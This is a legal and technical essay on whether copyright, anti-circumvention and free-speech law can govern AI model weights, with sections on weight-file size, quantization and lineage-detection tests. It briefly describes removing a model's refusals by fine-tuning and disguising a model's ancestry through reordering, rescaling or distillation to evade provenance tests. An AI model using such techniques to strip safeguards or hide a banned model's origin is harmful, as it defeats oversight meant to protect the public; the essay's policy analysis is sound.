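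In the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies explain that they test these abilities to learn what a model can do before releasing it. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both facts suggest that the models have purposes other than circumvention. The statement names no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect any lock on a copyrighted work. Much of the cryptography on the internet checks identities or protects payments, which section 1201 does not cover.

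Anthropic's earlier post *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* also shows that breaking cryptography differs from breaking the copy protection on a film. Researchers used a general model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that AACS uses. Neither attack affected a system in use. Breaking HAWK also would not decrypt anything, because a digital signature proves who sent a file but does not hide its contents.

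A plaintiff could try to argue that one part of the model is a circumvention tool. In *321 Studios* (2004), a federal court in California ruled against a DVD-copying program because part of it defeated CSS, even though the program had other uses. That argument is weak against a general model, whose ability to decrypt is spread across weights that also serve other tasks. It is stronger against a small add-on file trained specifically to break digital locks.

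The clearest case for liability is a model trained only to get past an access control. Suppose a site that publishes copyrighted articles uses CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block automated visitors, and a programmer trains a small image model only to solve them. In Reddit's lawsuit against SerpApi, a federal court in New York accepted in 2026 that such barriers can be access controls. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court also let a trafficking claim proceed against SerpApi, which offered a tool for getting past them. By the same reasoning, the programmer could be liable both for training the model and for posting its weights.

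Fine-tuned models are harder to judge. A user might train an open-weight model further on examples of broken software locks and publish the result as a tool for breaking such locks. The new model could still do unrelated tasks, such as translating a letter, but its maker would have produced it mainly for circumvention. A court could infer that purpose from the training examples and the description posted with the file.

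The marketing test can apply even if the weights are unchanged. A person who posts a general model and advertises it for stripping the locks from e-books could be liable, while the developer could lawfully offer the same file.

### Whether copyright protects weights

Suppose an outsider copies an encrypted weight file from a developer's server and decrypts it. The developer could sue under section 1201(a)(1) only if the encryption protected a copyrighted work. In July 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers applied this requirement to Google's section 1201 claims against SerpApi, which had collected Google's search results automatically. She permanently dismissed the claims for results that contained no copyrighted content, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. If weights have no copyright, decrypting them does not violate section 1201, however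 strong the encryption. The outsider could still face charges for stealing trade secrets.

US copyright requires a human author. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the U.S. Copyright Office refuses to register purely AI-generated works, and that the Supreme Court left that position standing in March 2026 by declining to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. That dispute was about a picture, but the same reasoning could weaken a claim to copyright in weights. A training procedure sets each value, and no engineer chose any of them or could explain why one is 0.031 and not 0.032. The cost of training does not help the claim, because the Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that effort alone does not earn copyright. Copyright also excludes methods and systems, and a court might see weights as the working part of a machine.

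Developers can reply that people make many creative decisions during training when they write the training program, select the data, write example answers and decide how the model should behave. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had arranged the pose, the costume and the light, though he had not placed each speck of the image himself. Copyright also protects object code, even though a compiler generates the ones and zeros from the programmer's source code. The Copyright Act defines a computer program as instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer to bring about a result, and weights arguably fit that definition.

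The comparison with object code is the best of these arguments, but training differs from compiling. A compiler translates what the programmer wrote, so the programmer's expression survives in the output. Training does not translate the training program, which gives entirely different weights when it runs on different data, and the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do.

The Copyright Office used similar reasoning about AI pictures in a January 2025 report, concluding that writing a prompt does not usually give a person enough control over the result to be its author. Developers control training far more closely than a prompt writer controls a picture, and they would name their staff as authors, whereas Thaler had named a machine. But the Office looks for human expression that people can perceive in the finished work, and it is hard to point to any in a list of weights.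 The question is still open because the Office was considering what models produce, not weights. Under present law, a developer who claimed copyright in the weights alone would probably lose.

A developer might avoid the problem by encrypting the weights together with software that its staff wrote. The software is clearly copyrighted, so anyone who broke the encryption would gain access to a protected work. Some courts also require a connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement, while others do not, and the judge in Reddit's case declined to choose between the two approaches. Copying the software along with the weights would probably meet either standard.

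### What counts as a lock and as breaking it

If copyright did protect weights, the developer would still have to prove that a technological measure controlled access to them and that the defendant circumvented it. Recent rulings on these points come mostly from lawsuits over scraping, the automatic collection of material from websites, which AI companies use to obtain training data. These rulings apply the definition of an access control from the DeCSS case to barriers much weaker than encryption.

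The weakest barrier was robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of ignoring it. law.co.il's *U.S. Courts Step-In to Rule on Digital Copyright* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". Three days later, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Stein refused to let the publisher amend its claim. The file works only if the automated visitor's maker chooses to obey it, so it does not control access. A licence that forbids using open weights in weapons research is the same kind of request.

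Courts have been more willing to recognize barriers that stop some visitors. Google and Reddit sued over SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated searches. SerpApi argued that SearchGuard could not be an access control because any human can read the results. Loeb & Loeb report that the judge in Reddit's case disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a house door that recognizes its residents' faces and stays shut for everyone else.

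Google had lost partly because it had not shown that SearchGuard operated with the authority of whoever owned the copyright in the pictures Google displayed. Reddit's lawsuit relied on the same system, but it could continue because Reddit described the terms of its agreements with its users and with Google in enough detail.

A dispute between record companies and Suno, an AI music generator, produced a fuller account of the law. The companies say Suno used a tool to defeat YouTube's "rolling cipher", which hides the address of the file behind each video. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, Saylor (2026) allowed them to add a circumvention claim in August 2026. Neither the Supreme Court nor his own appeals court had interpreted the definition of an access control, so he drew three principles from other courts, each of which affects stolen weights.

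**Encryption can count as an access control even if many people are allowed access.** The film service VidAngel, which decrypted DVDs with third-party software, argued that the encryption did not control access because VidAngel could have played the discs on a licensed player. An appeals court rejected this argument, much as the Second Circuit had rejected Corley's argument about people who buy DVDs. A developer could let customers run an encrypted model on their own computers and still claim that the encryption controlled access to the weights.

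**A lock does not control access if another route is open.** The printer maker Lexmark used an electronic check to keep out rival toner cartridges, and claimed that the check protected its printer software. It lost because anyone who bought a printer could read the software from its memory. In a later case, a company required a USB security device for one way of opening a drilling database but left the database readable with an ordinary program, and it lost too. A developer who encrypted the weights on one server but left a readable copy on a public one would have the same problem.

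This principle also protects people who alter open-weight models. Many developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and users can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The refusals limit what the model will do, but they do not hide the weights from someone who already has the file. Removing the refusals therefore does not circumvent an access control on the weights.

**Using the authorized process without permission is not circumvention.** In *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems* (2004), a company entered a rival's website with a password issued to someone else. The court held that the company lacked permission to use the password but had not bypassed the password protection itself. A thief who downloads the weights after logging in with an employee's stolen password might escape section 1201 for the same reason. An insider might too, because a computer normally has to decrypt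 the weights to run the model, and the insider may be able to copy them once they are decrypted.

These scraping rulings are early, and most decide only that a claim is plausible enough to continue. Saylor wrote that he could not yet tell how Suno's tools worked. Other judges have let similar claims proceed against the music generator Udio (Bloomberg Law, *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid*, 2026) and against ByteDance and Runway, which make video models (Law360, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*; Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*).

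Defendants repeatedly object that YouTube lets anyone watch its videos and blocks only downloading. If so, its cipher is a copy control, and section 1201 does not forbid circumventing those. Plaintiffs answer, according to Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims*, that one measure can control both access and copying. In April 2026, Whitford reported in *Sustained YouTube scraping claim in US a boost for creators; questions remain* that the industry was still waiting for an appeals court to rule on circumvention claims over scraping. A ruling for the defendants could weaken an AI developer's claim if customers could run its model freely but not copy the weights.

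Even in the developer's best case, a stranger who received the decrypted weights would not violate section 1201 by running them, because the file is no longer locked and is not a tool for unlocking anything else.

### A key that opens a weight file

The closest match to the AACS dispute would be one over a key that decrypts a protected weight file. A developer might send customers an encrypted model that runs only in the developer's software, with the key hidden inside. A customer could then extract the key, which might be only 32 bytes long, and post it online.

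The developer could argue, as the AACS licensing body did, that the key is a component of a circumvention tool. The developer would face the same objection, that the key's makers designed it for authorized use. It would also have a problem that the AACS body did not, because copyright clearly protects films but may not protect weights.

Whether using the key would be circumvention depends on how it was used. If a customer lent the key to a friend, who typed it into the developer's own software, the friend would resemble the company with the borrowed password. If the friend put it into a different program that wrote the decrypted weights to a hard drive, the case would look more like VidAngel's. In that case, the appeals court said that VidAngel "was never given the 'keys'", which only authorized players received. Saylor suggested that a tool using "an issued key" to read YouTube's cipher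 might count as authorized access, with a possible grey area between that and bypassing the cipher.

A developer who wanted to sue over a posted key would therefore want evidence that the poster meant it for use outside the authorized software. Instructions for extracting the weights, posted with the key, would help prove this.

The developer does not have to own the copyright to sue. The judges in both SerpApi cases relied on the statute's words "any person injured", so a company that hosted the model for its developer might also have a claim. But the lock must operate with the copyright owner's authority. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, nobody can give that authority, and both companies' claims fail. Either company would have a much better case if the lock also protected copyrighted software in the same file.

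### Weights as copies of the training data

A weight file might also be unlawful because it contains other people's work. Section 1201 does not address this, but under British copyright law a business may be liable for possessing or importing an "infringing copy" if it knows or has reason to believe the copy is infringing.

Getty Images, a picture agency, used these rules against Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. It had also complained about the training itself, but it withdrew that part during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The rest of this claim depended on whether the finished model, which people in Britain could download, was an infringing copy. IRIS Merlin lists what Getty had to prove:

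- somebody had imported the model into the United Kingdom, or possessed, sold or hired it out there, or offered it for sale or hire;
- the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy";
- Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that it was an infringing copy.

In November 2025 the High Court rejected the claim. Justice Joanna Smith found that Stable Diffusion did not store any of Getty's pictures and described its weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. On this view, a weight file is not a copy of the pictures used to train it, even if they influenced every number in the file.

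Getty got permission to appeal in December. It argues that an article can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody made an actual copy, and the judge who gave permission saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

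If Getty wins its appeal, a British company that runs an ordinary open-weight image model could be liable for possessing it, once it has reason to believe that the training would have infringed copyright in Britain. Private users would be safer, because the rule on possession covers only businesses. Until the Court of Appeal rules, the High Court's decision favours people who hold such models.

A German court reached the opposite result a week after the High Court's ruling. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German writers. OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. OpenAI replied that its models learn general patterns and do not store specific training data.

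The Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the weights, as Taylor Wessing (2025) translates the ruling. CMS explains that it did not matter that the model held them only as probability values spread across many weights, because prompts could reproduce them in recognizable form. German law allows copying for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court applied this exception to preparing the training data but not to the memorized lyrics. The court largely granted GEMA's requests for an injunction, information and damages. The decision is not final, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists an appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

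The two rulings are easier to reconcile on their facts than in their reasoning. The Munich judges had lyrics that the model had reproduced, while Smith found that Stable Diffusion stored no pictures. A model can memorize one work and learn only general patterns from another. The Munich court's approach is more convincing where a simple prompt retrieves a whole text, because a file can contain a work without resembling it, as a compressed music file does. But the approach gives little help with a model that can imitate a writer's style but cannot repeat a page.

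American courts have not settled whether a model's weights are copies of the works it was trained on. According to Taylor Wessing, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about books, did not analyse that question. He considered memorization only as a possible source of harm to the market for the books, and found little evidence of it. In a draft report that May, the Copyright Office saw a strong argument that copying a model's weights also copies any works the model has memorized.

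If US courts accept that argument, downloading such a weight file could infringe copyright, unless the downloader had a defence such as fair use. Keeping the file would not infringe, because US copyright law gives owners the right to control copying and distribution but not possession. A court could still order a defendant to destroy an infringing file at the end of a lawsuit. Such an order might remove a harmless model that had memorized song lyrics, but it would not affect a dangerous model trained entirely on licensed text.

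Copyrighted works memorized by a model would not give its developer a valid claim under section 1201 either. If a stolen model contained a songwriter's lyrics, its encryption would protect a copyrighted work, but the developer would normally have encrypted the model without the songwriter's authority.

### A law for copyright owners

Google lost to SerpApi when it tried to use section 1201 for a purpose other than protecting copyright. It complained that automated searches cost it money and undermined its investment in licensed content. SerpApi's lawyers answered that Google had named its system "SearchGuard" and not "CopyrightGuard". Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected several of their other arguments, but in passages quoted in Techdirt's *dmca 1201*, she held that the statute does not apply where the material behind the lock has no copyright. A government that used section 1201 out of worry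 about biological weapons or attacks on computer networks would have the same difficulty, because neither danger involves copyright.

The statute also lets the copyright owner decide who may decrypt a work, whether or not the work is dangerous. A developer could authorize anyone to decrypt a dangerous model, and a safety researcher who broke the encryption on a harmless one could face a lawsuit.

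Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Untangling AI Openness* that earlier restrictions on software targeted narrow categories of code, such as DVD decryption tools, whereas some recent AI proposals would in practice prevent the open release of the most advanced models. Section 1201 is one of the narrow restrictions. If a developer posts the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, nobody has bypassed a technical protection, and the only possible copyright owner, the developer, has consented. The government would need a different law to stop the developer or to punish people who download the file.

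## How a weight file differs from a short key

A new law against holding weight files would have to define what it bans. This would be easy for the AACS key, which is a single number short enough to print in a statute. A weight file is also a single number, but it is far too long to print, and a vast range of other numbers would work about as well.

### From 39 digits to trillions

A determined person can memorize the AACS key, because its sixteen bytes can be written as a number of at most 39 decimal digits, about as many as in four phone numbers.

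Now take a language model with 70 billion weights, each stored at 16 bits:

70 billion × 16 bits = 1.12 trillion bits = 140 billion bytes, or 140 gigabytes

Each decimal digit holds about 3.32 bits, so the file written in decimal is a number about 337 billion digits long. Reading it aloud at three digits a second without stopping would take more than 3,500 years.

The leading open-weight models are larger still. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first among them. Moonshot released the weights on 5 November through Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each.

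Developers often publish a more compact version. Kimi K3, the model's predecessor, also has 2.8 trillion weights but takes up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It is smaller because Moonshot trained it to work with weights stored at about 4 bits.

| Object | Size | Decimal digits |
|---|---|---|
| AACS key | 16 bytes | 39 at most |
| 70 billion weights at 16 bits | 140 gigabytes | 337 billion |
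| 70 billion weights at 4 bits | 35 gigabytes | 84 billion |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 terabytes | 3.8 trillion |

The protests against the film industry worked because DeCSS and the AACS key were short enough to go on a T-shirt or into a song. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, described weights as "a multi-gigabyte-sized list of numbers" that even a skilled engineer could not understand by reading. Muffett, in a blog post with the same title, called this "poppycock" and predicted that people would print model weights on T-shirts by 2026. A shirt has room for perhaps a thousand weights, which is enough for a small model like the spam filter but not for one that would worry a government.

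A shirt could, however, carry a fingerprint that leads to the file. The file-sharing system BitTorrent can find a download of any size from a fingerprint as short as 20 bytes, which people could copy as easily as they copied the AACS key. Courts would then face Kaplan's question about when the law may punish someone for linking.

### Changing the file and keeping the model

If even one of a key's 128 bits is wrong, decryption produces noise. However people wrote the AACS key, anyone could turn it back into the same sixteen bytes, so a ban on that number in any notation would cover every working copy.

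A model still works after small changes to its weights. Flipping the last bit of a 16-bit weight changes its value by less than one percent, and doing this to one weight makes no noticeable difference to the output. In a file of 70 billion weights, a person could flip the last bit of any selection of them, and the number of different files this allows has about 21 billion digits.

People already alter weight files for practical reasons, most commonly to save space by quantizing the model. Suppose four of its weights are 0.33, −0.15, 0.08 and −0.49. Four bits allow only sixteen values, so a program might choose a step of 0.07 and record each weight as the nearest whole number of steps from zero: 5, −2, 1 and −7. To run the model, the software multiplies these by 0.07 and gets 0.35, −0.14, 0.07 and −0.49. These are close enough to the originals for the model to give similar answers most of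 the time.

Quantizing the 70-billion-weight model to 4 bits per weight shrinks it from 140 gigabytes to about 35. Volunteers compress the largest models further. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* is a copy of Moonshot's model at 2.5 bits per weight, and GrEarl offers another at about 2 bits in *Kimi K3 GGUF*.

Fine-tuning moves many of the weights slightly. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) compared published versions of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, from before and after its developer trained it further to follow instructions. In a typical block of weights, the overall difference was about 9 percent. Unlike quantizing, fine-tuning is meant to change what the model does, such as by adding a skill or removing its refusals.

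Reordering changes the file without changing what the model does. A layer of a model does its arithmetic in hidden units, each with its own weights for what comes in and what goes out. Here is a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden units. The function f leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

output = 3 × f(2x + y) + 5 × f(x − y)

If x is 4 and y is 1, the output is 3 × 9 + 5 × 3 = 42. Now swap the units:

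output = 5 × f(x − y) + 3 × f(2x + y)

The sum is the same, but the file now lists the weights as 1, −1, 2, 1, 5, 3 instead of 2, 1, 1, −1, 3, 5. In a large model, adding in a different order can change only the rounding in the last digits.

Four hidden units have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. A layer with 4,096 units has about 10¹³⁰¹⁹. Each layer can have its own order, so a model with 32 such layers has more than 10⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ equivalent files. In some networks, a person can also double the weights going into a unit and halve the weights coming out without changing the output, since 1.5 × f(4x + 2y) equals 3 × f(2x + y). *FNF* (2026) points out that reordering and rescaling can disguise a model from tests that compare weights directly. A short program can do both without training data.

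A law could avoid printing billions of digits by listing each banned file's hash. SHA-256, a standard method, produces a 32-byte hash from a file of any length, and two different files practically never share one. But *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) notes that hashes fail after any change to the weights. Quantizing, fine-tuning or reordering them produces a new hash, as does flipping one bit. A list of hashes would help a website remove exact copies, but a crime defined by that list would miss anyone who had altered the file, even just to save disk space.

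A ban on one number misses its equivalents. To cover them, the law would have to ban a family of files and provide a test for which files belong to it. Kaplan solved this problem for DeCSS by defining it to include any program that did the same job, which anyone could check by trying the program on a DVD. Such a test is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because it does thousands of jobs and an unrelated model may do most of them equally well. A test based on whether a file was derived from the banned model would be narrower.

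### Tracing a model's ancestry

Training normally starts from random weights, so two developers who train models separately end up with very different weights even if they use the same data. A fine-tuned copy, however, keeps traces of its parent's starting point. Since 2025, researchers have developed several ways to detect these traces.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models share an ancestor by comparing their hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. If the models are unrelated, unit 1 in one should be no more likely to resemble unit 1 in the other than unit 700. If units with the same number are consistently the best matches, the models almost certainly share an ancestor. The researchers compared 21 models, which make 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion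 fragments of text, more than a third of the amount used to train its ancestor. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Meta's Llama 2.

Anyone can defeat that test by reordering the units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second one. It matches the two models' units twice, using a different set of weights each time. A person who reorders a layer has to reorder both sets the same way, so the two matchings still agree in related models. The test still worked when the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, but unlike the simpler test, it has no mathematical guarantee on its rate of false alarms.

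Thakur and Khoury avoid the matching step by multiplying the weights going into a layer by the weights coming out, so the order of the units cancels out. When they shuffled the hidden units in fine-tuned copies of four well-known models, a plain comparison of the weights lost more than 93 percent of its signal, while their score stayed the same. They also tried to erase the traces from a small network. Getting the score down to the level of an unrelated model reduced the network's performance by 1.5 percent, and keeping it reliably below that level reduced performance by 12 percent. Nobody has shown that the loss would be similar for a large language model.

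Ritch's method, Spanner, can also compare models of different shapes and sizes. It gives a distance from zero, for files that differ only in arrangement, to about 1.57, for unrelated models.

| Relationship between the two files | Spanner distance |
|---|---|
| Reordered or rescaled copy | Less than 0.00001 |
| 8-bit copy | 0.020 |
| 4-bit copy | 0.258 |
| 3-bit copy | 0.528 |
| Fine-tuned copy (median) | 0.141 |
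| Copy after long further training (median) | 1.441 |
| Model trained to imitate another's answers (median) | 1.568 |
| Unrelated models (median) | 1.568 |

Ritch tested Spanner on a published set of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, with each method adjusted to allow 1 percent false alarms. AWM, an older method, found all the related pairs, Spanner found 96.7 percent and another method, HuRef, found 86.7 percent. AWM's creators assembled the set, which may have favoured it. The set is also too small to measure rare errors well, since 1 percent of 90 pairs is less than one pair. In a larger test of 2,708 pairs, Spanner found 82 of the 83 parent-child pairs at the same false alarm rate.

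Even a false-positive rate of 1 percent would produce many false accusations if an agency checked enough files. Hugging Face listed 441,895 text-generating models on 23 November 2026, by Ritch's count. If 500 of them descended from a banned model, a test that finds 96.7 percent of such descendants would identify about 484. It would also flag 1 percent of the unrelated models, or about 4,400, so roughly nine out of ten accusations would be false.

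An agency could use a stricter threshold. That should work for ordinary fine-tuned copies, which are much closer to their parents than unrelated models are, but it would miss more of the heavily altered copies. Ritch estimates that the computing to compare 1,000 models of 8 billion weights each with one another would cost about $30, not counting download time.

An inspector may not have the file, for example when a company runs the model on its own servers and sells access. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) therefore compared only outputs in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They gave a suspect model and the model it was supposedly derived from the same random snippets of text and counted how often both chose the same next fragment. They checked whether the two agreed more often than the suspect did with unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent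 of the relationships the method reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real ones.

Identifying a model's family is harder without a particular parent in mind. The method in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) named the right family 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent by chance. Output tests might justify a demand to see the file, but a test that gets at least one accusation in twenty wrong should not be enough on its own to convict anyone.

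### Harmless relatives and unrelated copies

Lineage tests measure whether models are related, which is a poor guide to whether they are dangerous. Suppose someone fine-tunes a popular image model on abuse images, and a law bans the result and every related model. The tests by Ritch and by Thakur and Khoury cannot show which of two related models was made from the other. They would also match the popular model and harmless versions that other people had made from it. Prosecutors would need release dates or other records to work out which file came first, and probably also evidence of what each one can do.

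The law would also have to specify how closely related to a banned model another model must be for the ban to cover it. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) distinguishes models with independent origins, models from the same series and models that share a base. A developer may train two models in the same series separately, so a ban on one model and those derived from it would not necessarily cover the other.

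A lineage test can also miss a dangerous copy. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, so the new model learns to behave like the old one but inherits none of its weights. In one of Thakur and Khoury's experiments, distilled models scored about 0.002, while the lowest score for a true descendant was 0.855. Someone could evade a ban on a family of weights by distilling the model, though this takes far more computing than reordering its units. Another developer could train an equally dangerous model without using the banned one.

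Fine-tuning can make a model harder to trace to the weights it came from. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two weight-based fingerprints gave clearly lower scores on some fine-tuned models, although nobody had tried to disguise them. A possession ban would give people a reason to hide a model's origin, but Ritch did not test Spanner against anyone doing so, and Nikolić and colleagues mainly considered people who did not know how the test worked.

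Thakur and Khoury describe their result as "a similarity score, not a legal determination", and recommend combining it with release records and human review. But those records can be wrong. Ritch checked 101 models whose Hugging Face pages listed a parent model, and found two whose weights did not match it. Several others were closer to a different model than to the listed parent.

A person who trusted such a page could hold a descendant of a banned model without knowing it. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for businesses, advises companies to investigate the history of weights that were modified or came through an intermediary. A small company or a hobbyist may be unable to do that. An offence that required knowledge of the file's ancestry would protect them, but it would also make it harder to convict people who had chosen not to ask.

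### Revoking a key and recalling a model

A key works on one system, and the owner of that system can sometimes change it so that the key stops working. The AACS licensing body did this for new discs, although the leaked key still decrypted the old ones. A developer cannot disable weights it has already published. It can release a better model, but the old file keeps working. It could also write software that requires approval from its server before running the model, but anyone who holds the unencrypted weights can run them in other software.

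A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers has more control over a model than one that publishes them. It can close a customer's account or withdraw the model, and its computing capacity limits how many people can use it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its capacity. Once Moonshot published the weights, other organizations could host and modify the model themselves, and Moonshot no longer decided how many people used it or which safeguards stayed in place.

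A leaked AACS key also becomes less useful as the industry releases discs that it does not open, whereas a model keeps its abilities. Better defences may stop some of the attacks a model can help with, such as those that exploit a software flaw, but somebody has to build and install them.

The holder of a weight file also needs software and hardware to run it. The software is easy to get, and Moonshot's page gives instructions for several programs. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for the largest models. A 35-gigabyte copy of a 70-billion-weight model can run on a well-equipped desktop computer. For Kimi K3, Notebookcheck suggests a machine such as Nvidia's DGX B200, a server with 1,440 gigabytes of graphics memory. The published file is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, so part of the model would have to sit in slower memory.

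Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each fragment of text, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. This reduces the arithmetic but not the storage, because different fragments use different weights and the computer has to keep all the weights available.

### What would help or hinder a ban

Public copies of weight files are easier to control than copies of a short key because the files are so large. If each of the almost 700,000 pages that showed the AACS key in 2007 held one copy, together they took up about 11 megabytes. The same number of copies of Kimi K3 would fill more than a million terabytes. Few websites can afford to host such files, and the maker of the 2.5-bit copy asks for donations because of storage costs. Pressure on a handful of hosts could therefore remove much more of the public supply than the letters about the AACS key did.

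The size of a weight file does less to prevent private copying. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, Kimi K3 takes about 35 hours to download and a 35-gigabyte model takes about 47 minutes. Either fits on a portable drive, and an investigator would have no obvious way to notice a drive kept in someone's desk.

The need for hardware would help a government find people who run the largest models, because few people own suitable servers and those who rent them leave records with the provider. It would not help much in finding someone who only stores the file. Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle to running models as people compress them and as smaller models improve.

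Anyone can repost a key, but few organizations can train a leading model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, so a government could negotiate with most of the important developers directly. But these developers are not all in one country. Moonshot, in China, has published a model's weights, and Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026 (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Americans could download either model even if every American developer kept its weights private.

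Lawful uses are a stronger objection to restricting weights than to restricting the AACS key. Licensed players already contained the keys they needed, so a ban on posting one most affected researchers and people who wanted to play their discs on other machines. Open-weight models serve far more purposes. Cooley notes that companies can run them on their own computers without sending confidential data to an outside provider. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal. A legal threshold that covered only the most capable models would still restrict a hospital or laboratory that needed one of them, though not these farmers.

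A restriction would be most effective before a developer publishes its weights, when a government has one organization to deal with and few copies to find. Within weeks of publication, it may face thousands of people holding quantized and fine-tuned versions, many of whom use them for ordinary work. But a restriction before publication is also the most likely to raise the problem of prior restraint.

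## Whether free-speech law protects holding and sharing weights

Requiring developers to get permission before posting weights is a prior restraint only if posting them counts as speech. US courts have not settled whether it does, and in October 2026 Vagle still called the answer unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. Lawyers on both sides argue largely from two lawsuits over encryption software, which programmers often sum up as "code is speech".

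### What the encryption cases decided

In the 1990s the US government controlled encryption software as if it were a weapon, and anyone posting it online needed an export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. Rozenshtein recounts that the State Department refused to let him publish the source code or the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and the trial judge ruled that the source code was speech.

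In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority held that encryption source code, as cryptographers used it, "must be viewed as expressive for First Amendment purposes", because cryptographers wrote it to state hypotheses precisely, test them and check one another's work. The majority therefore found that the licensing rules were a prior restraint and lacked the required safeguards. The dissenting judge called source code "a building tool" whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

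Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about files for printing guns, showed that this ruling was narrower than the slogan. It applied only to source code in one field. In a footnote to the ruling, the judges gave no opinion on object code because they had no evidence of how people use it to express ideas. The ruling also has no legal force. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with a larger panel, and the government changed its encryption rules before the rehearing took place (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025, *Intentionally Unintentional*).

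Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs that showed how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, much as musicians use scores that most people cannot read. But it held that a rule aimed at what the code does should face only intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

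Both men had written text for other people to read, so neither court had to consider whether free-speech law protects a file of numbers that nobody wrote, such as model weights.

### Weights as instructions to a machine

Rozenshtein argues that code is speech only when it serves more to communicate between people than to run a machine. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but they share weights, which he says even engineers cannot read, so that a computer can run the model. He considers the objection that raw scientific data, such as seismograph output, is just as hard to read and may still deserve protection. He answers that scientists share such data to describe the world, whereas people share weights mainly to make a computer do something.

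*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) concludes that sharing weights is conduct, not speech. It also cites security research that treats weights as valuable operational assets that someone might steal or misuse. If a court agreed with the paper's conclusion, it would ask only whether a ban had a rational purpose, and almost any safety law would pass that test.

The Supreme Court protects some conduct, such as burning a flag, when a person intends to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein and the law professors Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield apply that test to weights. They find no message, because a training procedure set the numbers and nobody can read them. They accept, however, that some laws restricting models would violate the First Amendment, such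 as one forbidding AI systems to criticize the government.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect a model's training and inference algorithms as speech, but not its weights. They reason that engineers write the algorithms in ordinary programming languages, discuss them with colleagues and study them in graduate courses, while nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit excluded from protection in Bernstein's case.

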